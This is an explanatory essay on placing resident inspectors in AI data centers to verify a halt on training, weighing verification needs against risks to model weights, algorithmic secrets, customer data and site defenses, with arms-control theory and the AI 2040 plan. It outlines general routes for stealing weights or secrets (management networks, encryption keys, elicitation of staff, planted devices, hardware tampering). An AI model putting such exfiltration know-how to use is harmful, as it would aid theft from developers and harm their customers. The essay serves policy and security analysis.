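# Resident Inspectors and the Security of AI Trade Secrets and Model Weights

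## What resident inspectors would do and what developers fear losing

A resident inspector is an outside official or contractor who stays at a site for months or years to check that its operator is keeping a commitment. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission already keeps two at each commercial nuclear power plant, and American meat producers may not slaughter animals unless federal inspectors are on site. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) cite both as precedents in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that wants a halt to the most advanced AI development. Their draft would put inspectors in data centers, the buildings that hold the thousands of specialized chips on which companies train and run AI models. The inspectors would check that developers who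 promised to stop training large models had done so. The access they need for this may also expose secrets the developer needs to protect, a problem known as the transparency–security trade-off.

### Why a promise to stop could put people on site

The same chips can be used for training, the long computation that produces a model, and for inference, which is running the finished model to answer customers. A halt on training would normally let inference continue, so someone outside the company would have to tell the two apart. Satellites cannot do this. The Oxford report *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) explains that satellite images show a data center's rough scale, and other sources may reveal what hardware it holds, but the same hardware can run very different computations. Espionage might sometimes provide the missing information, but it is unreliable, and a government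 that discovers a violation by spying may stay silent to protect its source.

The developer also has to prove that no forbidden training is going on, usually by accounting for how its chips are used. A data center has a known number of chips, so every hour of chip time that the operator can explain leaves less time for hidden work. Someone then has to count the chips and test the explanations.

Instruments could in principle do most of this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to verify an agreement, none of which is a resident inspector: security features inside the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors for quantities such as power use, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. But many of the technical tools do not exist yet or have never been tested against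 someone determined to cheat. Scher and colleagues expect that owners could get around today's remote monitoring, and conclude that chips need either continuous on-site monitoring or an off switch until the technology matures. They estimate that good on-chip mechanisms are two to five years away. Expert estimates collected in the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to impossible.

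The verification tools were still unfinished in late 2026. Perrigo (2026), in *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race*, reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on the technology. On December 1, David (in Somerville) (2026), in *Recent work on AI workload verification*, judged that if governments agreed to a pause at that point, they would probably have to switch data centers off and check on them by means such as inspectors and satellites. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, had already stated that more physical access can often substitute for a missing technical method. On this view, resident inspectors are partly a stopgap, and the case for them weakens as the tools improve.

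Their daily work would be fairly routine. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) would have inspectors compare chip identifiers with a declared inventory, read activity logs, look for signs of tampering, examine records of large training runs and confirm that the site has its required security measures. Under the draft treaty, training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, the basic arithmetic steps of a computation) would also need written approval from inspectors at the facility, and larger runs would be banned. Even a data center with its power off would need monitoring, by people or by another approved method, in case somebody switched it back on.

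Proposals differ on whether inspectors need to live on site. The Oxford report describes inspectors who would check all the hardware once, return after maintenance or on suspicion, and make random visits. Frequent full inspections would be infeasible, since Nvidia alone shipped about 3.8 million data-center chips in 2023. The report's disagreement with Scher and colleagues is about whether seals, cameras and sensors can guard the equipment between visits. Visits are enough if they can, but inspectors have to stay if the operator can defeat these devices.

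A resident inspector differs from a visiting one mainly in time spent on site. A visitor comes on a schedule or at short notice and sees what the site has prepared. A resident also sees the unprepared days, and over a year would learn the shift patterns, the maintenance habits and the names of the people who hold the keys. An ordinary hired auditor works under a contract and checks evidence such as documents, code or test results against a standard, often without needing to be near a chip. A remote sensor cannot be bribed and records only what it is built to measure, but its owner may still feed it false signals. Someone must also install it and check that it remains intact, which a resident could do.

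### Who would employ them

The same badge means different things depending on who pays the person wearing it. Four employers are plausible.

Inspectors from a national regulator, like nuclear and meat inspectors, would be the most familiar kind. They would be subject to the same courts as the company. Their weakness is that foreign governments have little reason to accept another government's word about its own companies.

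A private audit firm could start sooner, since it would need only a contract to get access. But it might also work for the developer's competitors, or hope to. Under a treaty, all sides would have to trust the firm. The UN Scientific Advisory Board cites the difficulty of finding such a third party as one reason that building verification into hardware is attractive instead.

An international body would resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) treats data-center inspections by such a body as a long-term goal and notes that the IAEA's own model inspection agreement came only in the early 1970s, more than a decade after the agency's founding. Having an international body employ the inspectors would not necessarily keep information from national governments. In the draft treaty,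 the technical body would share information about declared training runs with both the United States and China.

The last possible employer is a rival state, the party that inspections most need to convince. American and Soviet inspectors lived outside each other's missile plants under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987. Under the draft AI treaty, inspectors representing the United States and China would both have to approve a monitored training run. Scher and colleagues allow for more automated checks and less physical access for foreign inspectors at the most sensitive facilities, but concede that other parties may find such exceptions unfair.

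### What the developer could lose

Developers speak of "security" as one thing. At least four kinds of asset are at stake, and an inspector's access bears on each differently.

Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them can run it. Sella Nevo, who directs a research center at the policy institute RAND, explained their appeal to thieves in *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). The computing for GPT-4 cost an estimated $78 million and for Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, and newer models cost more. Running a stolen copy costs under half a cent per thousand tokens (short pieces of text). The thief also escapes the developer's monitoring and can train away the model's refusals. This makes weights attractive to states that want to catch up and to criminals who want an unrestrained tool. Nevo argues that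 stolen weights could give a thief years of advantage, and that a model capable of doing something terrible remains so after a better one appears. A halt on training would keep a stolen model useful for even longer, since fewer new models would replace it.

Nevo also calculates the risk of a leak by insiders. Suppose 50 employees can read the weights and the company is 98 percent sure that each will not leak them. If their choices are independent, the chance that at least one leaks is 1 − 0.98^50, or about 64 percent. Adding four equally trustworthy inspectors with the same access raises it only to about 66 percent. At a company where only five employees can read the weights, the same four inspectors would raise it from about 10 to 17 percent. So inspectors add more risk at developers that have done more to limit access. The calculation assumes that inspectors can read the weights, which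 they would not need to do to count chips. It also assumes 98 percent confidence in each inspector, which nobody would have in an officer of a rival state's intelligence service.

Algorithmic secrets are unpublished knowledge of how to build or train better models, such as architectures, training recipes and the results of failed experiments. Competing developers would want them most, along with any state that has chips and engineers but weaker methods. Thiergart (2025), in *Security*, considers them harder to protect than weights, because a valuable secret may be only a couple of lines of code, which a person can remember. Losing these secrets would speed up a competitor's research and could help a saboteur understand how the system works. It could also undermine the halt, since better algorithms let a developer or state that cheats train a more capable model on fewer chips. Under the draft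 treaty, the developer must report all the training code and data for every monitored run, and inspectors check that the code uses only approved techniques.

The third asset, customer and training data, belongs partly to people who take no part in the negotiation. Scher and colleagues expect that training data may include health records, banking data, classified material and other companies' trade secrets, and that chips in use may hold military secrets or sensitive user data. Intelligence services or blackmailers would want this data. A leak would hurt the customers first, and the developer would then face their lawsuits and lose their business. A competitor who learned how the developer selects and prepares its training data would also gain something close to an algorithmic secret.

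Finally, inspectors could learn about the site's defenses, such as where the guards stand, which doors the cameras miss, how the networks connect, and what would fail if the cooling stopped. A thief would want this knowledge to come back for the weights. A hostile state might want it for sabotage, which Thiergart fears could put a leading developer permanently behind at a critical moment. *Verification for International AI Governance* is optimistic about inspectors because a person using only human senses would perceive little beyond building layout, hardware inventory and hardware connections. This is a good argument about weights, which nobody can read off the outside of a server, but a poor one about defenses, because layout and connections are much of what an attacker would want to know. The checklist from Wasil and colleagues also has inspectors examine security measures directly. Some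 vulnerability is even deliberate, since the draft treaty gathers chips into declared sites partly so that other parties could disable them if a government persisted in breaking the agreement.

### Trade secrets, classified information and RAND's five levels

A trade secret is information that has economic value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to protect. It does not need official approval. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue someone who takes or misuses the secret, but the protection ends once the information becomes generally known. Information becomes classified when an authorized government official decides that its disclosure could damage national security. Only people with a clearance and a need to know may then see it, and a leak does not by itself declassify it.

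The weights of a commercial model are ordinarily a trade secret and not classified, since a private company made them for its own use. The company may therefore show them to an auditor under a nondisclosure agreement without asking anyone. It cannot do the same with a government customer's classified files, even when they are stored on its own servers. A security clearance does not entitle its holder to read a company's training code. A government could, however, turn some trade secrets into state secrets. Under the US Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making nuclear weapons is restricted from the moment of its creation, even if a private company creates it. Scher and colleagues point to that law as a precedent for controls on AI research. If a government applied the same rule to training methods, foreign inspectors would need its permission to see them.

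Specialists describe how well a developer protects its weights using five security levels from a 2024 RAND report that Nevo led. A system at SL1 can probably stop amateurs. SL2 is meant to stop professional hackers looking for an easy opening, SL3 cybercrime syndicates and insiders, SL4 the routine operations of the most capable state agencies, and SL5 the same agencies when the theft is a top priority. Thiergart, who was then co-leading an industry task force on SL5, estimated in May 2025 that most leading developers were finishing SL2 or settling into SL3, with a few starting on SL4 and some much lower. A resident inspector is a kind of insider, so a developer below SL3 would have little protection against a dishonest inspector. If the inspector works for a rival state, the relevant level may be SL5.

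As of December 2026, no public report describes a resident inspector in any AI data center. Proposals still focus on preparation. IFP, a Washington think tank, recommends that the US government use its AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures, and that US agencies agree on guidelines for protecting weights and test them in a government facility. Much of the evidence about resident inspectors therefore comes from other fields, above all arms control, espionage cases and the vetting of people who handle secrets. The comparison with arms control is limited because a thief can copy a model's weights and leave the originals in place, which is harder to notice than a missile missing from a factory.

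## The theory of why verification exposes secrets

*Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) develops a general theory of the transparency–security trade-off to explain why rivals rarely agree to limit arms, even though an agreement could often give them the same balance of power more cheaply. Coe and Vaynman argue that a state that means to comply could prove it by letting inspectors go everywhere, but that states refuse because the inspectors would also learn things unrelated to the agreement. Fear that the other side will cheat in secret, the usual explanation, is therefore incomplete in their view.

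### A floor and a ceiling on inspection

Their model has two states: a host that could secretly build a forbidden weapon, and an inspecting state that wants to know whether it is doing so. For a halt on AI training, the forbidden weapon would be a newly trained model. In each period the two states divide something worth 1. If the agreement collapses, they enter a costly conflict, either an arms race or a war.

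Inspection gives a chance τ (tau) of catching the host in any period in which it cheats. It may also raise W(τ), the value the inspecting state could expect from a conflict, because its inspectors have seen where the host is weak. An agreement has to meet two conditions. The transparency requirement is that secret cheating must not pay:

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλ(N − P) − k

The right-hand side is the host's incentive to cheat. Cheating costs k and succeeds with probability λ. Success is worth N to the host, while getting caught and punished leaves it with P. The factor δ, which is below 1, discounts the future. On the left-hand side, S is the value the agreement saves by avoiding punishment, and therefore the most the inspecting state can offer to reward compliance. The host loses this reward if its effort succeeds, because the new weapon then becomes known, or if inspectors detect a failed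 effort.

The security requirement is that neither side should do better by walking out:

1 + δW(τ) + δ[λN + (1 − λ)C] − k ≤ 1/(1 − δ)

The right-hand side is the total benefit the two states can share, now and in the future. On the left, the 1 is the benefit from the current period, which they have already divided. δW(τ) is what the inspecting state could get by exploiting its knowledge and starting a conflict. The remaining terms are what the host could get by expelling the inspectors and then arming, where C is the host's value if its first attempt fails. When the left side is greater than the right, no division of the benefits will keep both states in the agreement.

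The transparency requirement therefore sets a minimum for τ, and the security requirement sets a maximum. An agreement is possible only if the minimum is no greater than the maximum. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results also hold when both states can arm and inspect each other.

If inspection revealed nothing except compliance, W would not rise with τ and the ceiling would disappear. In the model, an agreement would then always be possible, however strong the temptation to cheat, and would never require certain detection. Suspicion of the host therefore prevents a deal only if the inspecting state also cannot credibly promise not to use what it learns.

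### A worked example with invented numbers

Every number in this example is invented. Let δ be 0.9, so the total to be shared is 10. A secret training effort costs the host 0.3 per period and has a 20 percent chance of success, which would be worth 8.5. With no agreement and no inspection, an arms race leaves each state with 4.5 and wastes the remaining 1.

Suppose that inspectors roam freely, reading code and studying the site's defenses. Inspection thorough enough to catch all cheating would shift 2 units from the host to the inspecting state in any later conflict, and weaker inspection would shift proportionally less. W is then 4.5 + 2τ, P is 4.5 − 2τ and C is 4.5. The conditions become:

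- Transparency: 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.42 + 0.36τ, so τ must be at least 0.67.
- Security: 9.52 + 1.8τ ≤ 10, so τ can be at most 0.27.

No agreement is possible, because inspectors would have to catch cheating at least 67 percent of the time and the arrangement stops being safe above 27 percent.

Now suppose the two states redesign the inspections. The inspectors count chips and read sealed meters but see no code, and perfect detection would shift only 0.8 units:

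- Transparency: 0.18 + 0.72τ ≥ 0.42 + 0.144τ, so τ must be at least 0.42.
- Security: 9.52 + 0.72τ ≤ 10, so τ can be at most 0.67.

Any detection rate between 42 and 67 percent will now support an agreement, even though the host would gain as much from a successful secret model as before. The maximum workable rate rises because each unit of detection reveals less to the inspecting state. The minimum falls because the inspecting state has less to gain from conflict and so needs a smaller share to stay in the agreement, which leaves more to reward the host.

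### How well the theory fits the past, and AI

Coe and Vaynman test the model on three periods of arms competition. Between the world wars, the great powers limited battleships without any inspections, since spies could easily see such large ships under construction. Limits on armies and air forces would have needed inspectors. Britain opposed them, partly because they would have revealed that its stocks of war material had "dwindled to a dangerously low level", as the Admiralty put it. Britain had guaranteed France's security against Germany, and ministers feared that France would stop relying on the guarantee if it learned of the shortage. An AI developer with poor security might also want to keep inspectors out to hide its weakness.

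The Cold War case resembles the redesign in the example. American negotiators first proposed that inspectors could visit missile-related sites anywhere and at any time, then concluded that they could not accept such inspections on their own territory. The INF Treaty, which banned a class of missiles, came only after they narrowed the access. An inspecting state can also badly misread a refusal, as happened in Iraq. Iraq had suspended its weapons programs by 1996, but Saddam Hussein kept obstructing inspections that might have exposed how his guards protected him. American officials took the obstruction as a sign of hidden weapons.

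These histories show that officials voiced concern about the trade-off, but they cannot establish that governments would have reached agreements without it, because those governments had other reasons to keep arming.

The model also leaves out some of what an AI developer fears. It has only two players, so a leak can help only the inspecting state. An inspector who sold model weights to a criminal group would harm the developer without strengthening the inspector's government. A host in the model also recovers its earlier position by expelling the inspectors. That may be roughly true of troop positions, which can change, but a foreign laboratory that has learned a training recipe still knows it after the inspectors leave.

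### Dual-use technology and the pessimistic case

The gap between the floor and the ceiling depends partly on two properties of the technology, which Vaynman and Volpe (2023) identify in *Dual Use Deception*. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a technology's military uses from its civilian ones. Low distinguishability raises the floor because inspectors have to look more closely. Integration is how widely armed forces and the civilian economy use the technology. High integration lowers the ceiling because an inspector who comes to check one thing sees many others.

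Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 armament technologies as 29 cases, because some technologies changed character over time. They call the combination of low distinguishability and high integration a "dead zone" for arms control. Five cases fall in this zone: cyber weapons, drones, motor vehicles, biotechnology since 1953 and space technology since 1970. States reached an agreement only on biotechnology, and that agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, has no verification protocol.

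Both problems can arise at once, as they did with anti-satellite weapons. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it, and Soviet negotiators wanted the American space shuttle on the list of banned weapons. In 1984 the Reagan administration acknowledged that inspection could in principle distinguish weapons from peaceful spacecraft, but judged that inspection would reveal too much about American military and civilian systems.

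Civilian and military uses of nuclear technology are just as hard to tell apart, since the same plant can enrich uranium for a reactor or a bomb. But nuclear technology is separate from the rest of the economy and the armed forces, so an inspector in an enrichment plant learns little about tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe think this helps explain why states accepted intrusive nuclear inspections. In 1967, West German officials worried that the Soviets would use international inspectors for industrial espionage, but they also saw that inspections would show Moscow that West Germany was not building a bomb.

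Vaynman and Volpe expect efforts to control AI to face "insurmountable challenges". The difference between a military AI system and a civilian one may lie deep in its code, so an inspector would need to see its inner workings. States would refuse this access because the same algorithms may be used in many other weapons and products. Vaynman and Volpe suggest regulating what states do with AI instead of what they possess, but concede that a response would then come only after the damage. That would be too late for a halt intended to prevent a dangerous model from being created.

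Coe and Vaynman's pessimism applies only partly to a halt on training. AI is not among the 24 technologies, because the data set excludes technologies that merely enable weapons. And a ban on all large training runs does not require anyone to tell military training from civilian. Coe and Vaynman mention a similar option for the interwar powers, which could have banned all motor vehicles to avoid having to identify the military ones. They would have lost civilian cars and trucks. A halt on training would likewise give up the benefits of new models, but it would simplify what inspectors have to determine.

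However, it does not make the building less sensitive, and inspectors must still distinguish training from inference. Politics matters as well as technology. In a 2026 book on arms control, Vaynman argues that states that expect deception can still take a calculated risk on intensive verification because they are uncertain about a rival's domestic politics.

### Three ways to ease the trade-off

One response is to show inspectors less. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that the severity of the trade-off depends on how specific the revealed information is. A method that proved compliance and disclosed nothing else might face no trade-off. For AI, the ideal would be a computer system that keeps all data private while proving that every computation followed the rules. The authors believe that cryptography and specialized hardware could approximate this within a few years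 of serious effort, though never perfectly. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, W would hardly rise with τ, and the dead zone would disappear.

In principle, this is a good answer to Vaynman and Volpe, who assume that verifying an AI system means disclosing its algorithms. But the equipment is unfinished, and both sides would still have to inspect the hardware and monitor it for tampering. The privacy-preserving methods would therefore protect code and weights better than the layout of the building. The same authors also recommend that governments avoid placing AI facilities beside sensitive military equipment, a cheaper measure that would help protect other secrets.

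Another response is to let inspectors see what they need but restrict what they can pass on. Coe and Vaynman discuss a neutral monitor that would report only whether the host had complied. Both states would have to trust it, and either might fear that the other had placed spies in it, as the United States reportedly did with the UN inspectors in Iraq.

Staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, have tried a small version of such controls inside AI companies. In its first embedded testing exercise, according to a METR evaluator who writes for the blog Planned Obsolescence, only one employee had access to the company's information, and he spent three weeks hiding what he knew from his manager. In a separate study, only a small group could discuss companies' full answers to written questions for months. When more colleagues could join the discussion, they raised a set of new considerations.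 Such secrecy protects the developer but deprives evaluators of colleagues who might notice their mistakes.

The remaining response is to stop keeping the secret.

### The AI 2040 transparency plan

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July 2026, is a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, until 2040. The scenario is meant as a recommendation, not a prediction. *AI 2040* compares four ways to handle research secrets and favors the most open.

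Under total research transparency, nearly all AI algorithms, code and experiments would become public almost at once. Model weights and some training data would stay in a database that no human could view. To stop anyone from smuggling them out, the data center would limit all outgoing data to about one megabyte per second. The limit alone would only slow a thief, since a one-terabyte model would pass through in under twelve days. But the plan also includes copying all outgoing data to a public database and auctioning the right to send it, so a thief would have to outbid everyone else and disguise the weights in data that anyone could inspect.

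Filtered transparency would put researchers, chips, and American and Chinese auditors inside a guarded boundary. Approved reports could leave, perhaps redacted. Weights could go to the data centers that serve customers, and people could go home. Algorithmic security would instead keep the researchers and auditors inside and forbid them to communicate with anyone outside. These auditors would be resident inspectors in the strictest sense, and their governments would have to rely on their judgment while hearing almost nothing from them.

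The last proposal, "Shut it all down", would ban AI research that needs large amounts of computing. It is the closest of the four to a halt on training. Chip declarations and physical inspections could enforce it without giving inspectors digital access to the algorithms.

| Proposal | Who could see new algorithms | Estimated share of algorithms that would leak |
|---|---|---|
| Total research transparency | The public | About 67% |
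| Filtered transparency | Researchers and auditors, who may leave the site | About 47% |
| Algorithmic security | Researchers and auditors, who may not leave | About 14% |
| Shut it all down | Nobody, since large-scale research stops | No estimate |

The authors call these figures very rough. They say they are not security experts and invite experts to make their own forecasts. The figure for total transparency is below 100 percent because some progress comes from large datasets, which would remain locked away.

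The gap between 47 and 14 percent is the most relevant to inspectors. The two proposals differ mainly in whether people may leave, and the authors expect algorithms to leak mostly through what departing people remember. Most of these people would be researchers, who know far more than an inspector who counts chips, so the figures are weak evidence of how much inspectors alone would leak. But they suggest that searching bags at the exit would accomplish less than limiting what each person learns.

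The plan gives no estimate for a shutdown because no new algorithms would appear. But a developer that stopped training would still have its old algorithms in its files and its employees' memories. The shutdown proposal protects these algorithms only if inspectors can confirm the halt without reading code.

The authors accept leaks because they worry more about bad regulation than about covert projects. If outsiders could see the research, they could challenge a company's safety claims, and rival companies would have less reason to race for an algorithmic advantage they would immediately have to share. The METR evaluator at Planned Obsolescence agrees that compliance would become almost trivial to check, but expects a more limited system based on outside audits because the plan would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and give up much of the American lead over China.

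Publishing research would not protect customers' data either. The critique *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan would let governments read most of what people send to AI systems, because monitors would tap the data centers' optical cables. One of the plan's authors replied that the plan could still work if far more of what people send went unrecorded.

In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to the bargain itself, arguing that access to American algorithms is what would attract China to the agreement and also what Washington would be least willing to give. This objection shows a limit of the third response. Publication leaves inspectors with fewer secrets to steal only because the developer has already given those secrets to everyone, including the rival state.

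Friedman also rejects the claim that the plan's verification would be "trustless", meaning that neither government would have to rely on the other's good faith. Each would still have to trust the declared chip counts, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the people who settle disputes. Each would also have to trust the other not to use inspections to spy. Total research transparency would not remove the risk of spying, because weights, customer data and the site's defenses would remain secret.

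Coe and Vaynman's security requirement concerns the same danger but can be met without good faith, because an inspecting state will leave the host's secrets alone if it gains more from the agreement than it would from exploiting them. Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations and limited inspections of declared civilian data centers, with concessions that either side can reverse. This would give an inspecting state less to exploit, but it would also leave more places where a host could train in secret.

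## What an inspector could carry out of a data center

An inspector might be able to memorize a training method, but model weights are so large that taking them out of a data center requires a network connection or a storage device. Inspectors are therefore a greater threat to algorithmic secrets than to weights, unless they can reach the hardware or log in to the computers that hold the weights.

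### A terabyte and a page

A model with one trillion parameters, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, or eight trillion bits. A page of text with 3,000 characters takes up about three kilobytes. The table shows how long it would take to transfer each out of the data center at different speeds.

| Speed | Time for the model | Time for the page |
|---|---|---|
| A person typing five characters per second | About 6,300 years | 10 minutes |
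| 5 kilobits per second | About 51 years | 5 seconds |
| 1 megabyte per second | 11.6 days | 0.003 seconds |
| 1 gigabyte per second | About 17 minutes | 0.000003 seconds |

The 5-kilobit rate is a benchmark from *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026), a study of hidden signals by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). At that rate, even a model of 70 billion parameters would take more than three years to move. *AI 2040* proposes limiting outgoing data to one megabyte per second, and networks inside data centers easily reach one gigabyte per second. A thief could halve the model's transfer times by compressing each parameter to half a byte, with some loss of quality.

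Because these files are large, RAND's 2024 report on protecting weights, led by Nevo, advised developers to keep all copies on a few monitored systems and let fewer people read them. For the longer term, it also suggested physical limits on the bandwidth between those systems and the outside world. RAND considered a model's architecture harder to protect than its weights, for the same reason that Thiergart gives about algorithmic secrets. The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, agrees, calling weights "uniquely defensible" in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*.

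RAND has since extended its analysis to what people can memorize. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) lists 44 ways to steal "algorithmic insights", its term for algorithmic secrets. Of these, 38 come from the 2024 report, and five of the six additions depend on people who watch, listen or talk, including former employees who take their knowledge with them.

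Some insights take a few sentences to explain, and others take tens of thousands of lines of code. Nobody could memorize that much code, but 50,000 lines of 40 characters each come to only two megabytes, which someone could transmit in under an hour at 5 kilobits per second. A data rate limit that protects weights for decades would hardly protect code.

The most valuable insights may also be among the easiest to leak. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues see no strong link between an insight's value and how easy it is to protect. The central idea of the transformer, the design behind today's language models, could have leaked in a casual conversation at a party. Someone with the chips, data and engineers to use such an idea can apply it to several generations of models, whereas stolen weights provide only one model.

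### Walking the floor

An inspector who only walks around sees racks of servers, cables, pipes, doors, cameras and guards. *Verification for International AI Governance* considers it "exceedingly unlikely" that human senses would reveal anything highly sensitive to such an inspector. The paper points out that inspectors worked successfully in much more sensitive places under the INF Treaty, but concedes that inspectors can notice more than their task requires.

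The claim holds for customer data and most algorithmic secrets as well as for weights. The cabling may give a small hint about a developer's computations, because developers try to group chips to suit them, but this reveals far less than a training recipe would.

An inspector could learn the weaknesses in a site's defenses from a visit. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes a tour in November 2024 in which former special forces operators and intelligence professionals quickly found weaknesses in a data center that housed AI hardware for a large cloud company. Harris and Harris joined the tour for the consultancy Gladstone AI. One operator estimated that an attack costing less than $20,000 could destroy a key component of the facility, which was worth about $2 billion. The data center's head of security expected repairs to take at least six months.

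Harris and Harris redacted the details, so outsiders cannot check these estimates. They were also arguing for a much larger government role in AI security. But the tour is a fairly direct test of what people can learn by looking around and asking questions, such as who made the fire alarms and which company constructed the building. An engineer who came to count chips might have missed the same weaknesses, but a rival state could send someone who would notice them.

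Even an inspector without such training would learn the guards' routines and how quickly someone responds to an alarm. An escort cannot prevent this, because the inspector also observes the escort's habits. After an inspector leaves, the site can change its guard schedule and move its cameras, but it can hardly move its walls, power supply or cooling plant. One of the operators thought that simple, cheap additions could block the least expensive versions of the attack, so a developer could reduce this risk by having its own experts look for weaknesses before any inspectors arrive.

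### Reading screens and talking with staff

An inspector also needs no equipment to read or listen. How much an inspector learns this way depends on what staff leave in view and what they say.

In a 2016 trial at 46 companies in eight countries, security testers tried to capture sensitive information by looking around. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues report that the testers succeeded in 91 percent of attempts, and that 49 percent of attempts took less than 15 minutes. The trial is weak evidence about training recipes, because it counted sensitive information of any kind and the testers were looking for it. But it suggests that an inspector who tried to see something sensitive in an ordinary office would usually succeed.

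A data center technician tracing a fault might have a customer's data, a log from an old training run or a camera feed open on a screen where an inspector could see it. This puts every asset except the weights at risk. The weights can be at risk indirectly, because an inspector could also see a password that helps someone gain access to them. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues cite a figure from RAND's earlier report that 57 percent of employees write passwords on sticky notes.

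Conversation mostly threatens algorithmic secrets and defenses. The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted worried most about human sources. One method is elicitation, in which a spy steers an apparently innocent conversation toward a secret. AI researchers are easy targets because they are used to discussing their work openly and may not know which details their employer wants to protect.

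Inspectors would be unusually well placed to get trade secrets from employees because their job is to ask technical questions. If an inspector asks why a large job stopped in the middle of the night, the answer may be necessary to rule out hidden training, but it may also reveal how the developer's software divides work among its chips. The employee has no reliable way to tell whether the inspector is checking for hidden training or trying to learn how the software works.

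How much an inspector could learn therefore depends heavily on where they work. Much of a developer's algorithmic knowledge is on researchers' laptops, in chat messages and in meeting rooms, which may be far from any data center. An inspector who stays in the data halls would mostly meet technicians and guards, who probably know more about the building than about training methods. Inspectors could learn more if they may enter research offices or, as in the draft treaty, must check training code.

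*Verification for International AI Governance* uses a separate word, "assessor", for a person who examines code, data or models to judge whether they comply. The paper is optimistic about the use of human senses, but not about using people for this job. A developer can verifiably erase a computer's memory after an assessment, but not a person's. According to the paper, people probably couldn't add much to what software finds in very large files, such as training data or finished models. They could be useful with smaller documents, such as a plan for how a model will run. However, a person is also most likely to remember these smaller documents.

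### Carrying phones, cameras and instruments

An inspector may remember only the outline of a diagram, but a phone camera can record all of it, which makes leaks of algorithmic secrets, customer data and site defenses more precise. Harris and Harris found that employees and visitors often have difficulty photographing data halls, but considered the security of these sites very uneven overall.

Inspectors could also leave devices behind. An inspector would need only brief access to a room to hide a microphone, which would keep working after they left. The Soviet Union hid one in a carved seal that it gave to the US embassy in Moscow in 1945, and the Americans did not find it until 1952. In a data center, a microphone would do the most damage in rooms where staff discuss faults and security problems.

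A pocket-sized drive can hold a terabyte, and a limit on network traffic would not stop an inspector from walking out with a full one. But the inspector would first have to connect it to a machine that can read the weights, and filling it would take about 17 minutes even at one gigabyte per second. An empty drive adds little risk if the inspector never gets near such a machine.

Inspectors' own instruments are harder to deal with, because inspectors may need them and the developer cannot easily tell what else the instruments record. Experiments have shown that power use and radio emissions can reveal information about a computation. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider it impractical to steal a whole set of weights this way, but more feasible to steal an insight or an encryption key.

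The encryption key is a partial exception to the argument from size. A typical key has 256 bits, far less than a page of text, yet it can decrypt a terabyte of weights. Bandwidth limits would still help, because the thief would also need a copy of the encrypted file. But if a developer relied on encryption alone, anyone who carried out the key could get the weights, because nothing else would protect the encrypted file.

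### Touching the hardware

Someone may have to open a server to confirm that it contains the declared chips. If an inspector does this, all four assets may be at risk. Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *Lawfare* that a person inside a data center where American and Chinese companies both rent space can plant a spying device or alter hardware without a complex hack. Altered hardware could copy weights, code or customer data as they pass through it, or weaken the network's defenses.

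Encryption may not prevent this. Many recent AI chips offer confidential computing, which is meant to protect data even while a chip is processing it. *Verification for International AI Governance* warns that a state with physical access to the hardware might defeat this protection and steal data or change how the system behaves. The paper is optimistic about inspectors who look at the equipment, so in its view the important question is whether they can also touch it.

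Inspectors could also come close to the weights while collecting data that seems harmless. Servers contain small controllers that monitor temperature, voltage and power, and keep running when the main computer is off. Some data centers connect these controllers through a separate management network. IAPS lists management networks among the routes by which an intruder could move weights out of a data center, and considers such routes neglected. An inspector who wanted to see how hard the chips were working might well ask for readings from these controllers. Sending the readings out through a one-way link would be safer for the developer than letting the inspector connect to the network, but the inspector would then need another way to check that the readings were genuine.

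Nobody outside the chip companies can say with much confidence how hard it would be to tamper with the hardware because, as IAPS notes, the designs are secret and therefore hard for independent researchers to study. Specialists also disagree about how much physical protection is worth paying for. Of the 20 experts Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted, some with a background in conventional cybersecurity questioned the need for measures such as soundproofing and shielded rooms, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential against states. The intelligence experts' experience is more relevant if a rival state employs the inspectors.

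A developer can avoid much of the risk by having its own technicians open the servers while inspectors watch. The inspectors would then learn little more than they could by walking the floor. But the inspectors would need to be sure that the technicians had opened the right servers and had not replaced anything beforehand.

### Holding login credentials

How much a login exposes depends on what the account can do. An account that shows only the number of active chips reveals little. One that can read training logs reveals algorithmic secrets, and an administrator's account may give access to the weights, customer data and security settings. With that access, distance and locked doors offer no protection, and data may be copied at close to the fastest speed in the table.

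An account with limited access can also lead to broader access, since intruders often use one login to obtain others. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues' experts thought that even the weakest class of attacker, roughly one person with a few days and $1,000, could exploit exposed logins. An inspector with a legitimate account would start from a better position than that attacker. The inspector might also meet fewer checks than on an ordinary company network. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* notes that the networks linking AI chips lack the points where security systems would normally inspect traffic and enforce rules.

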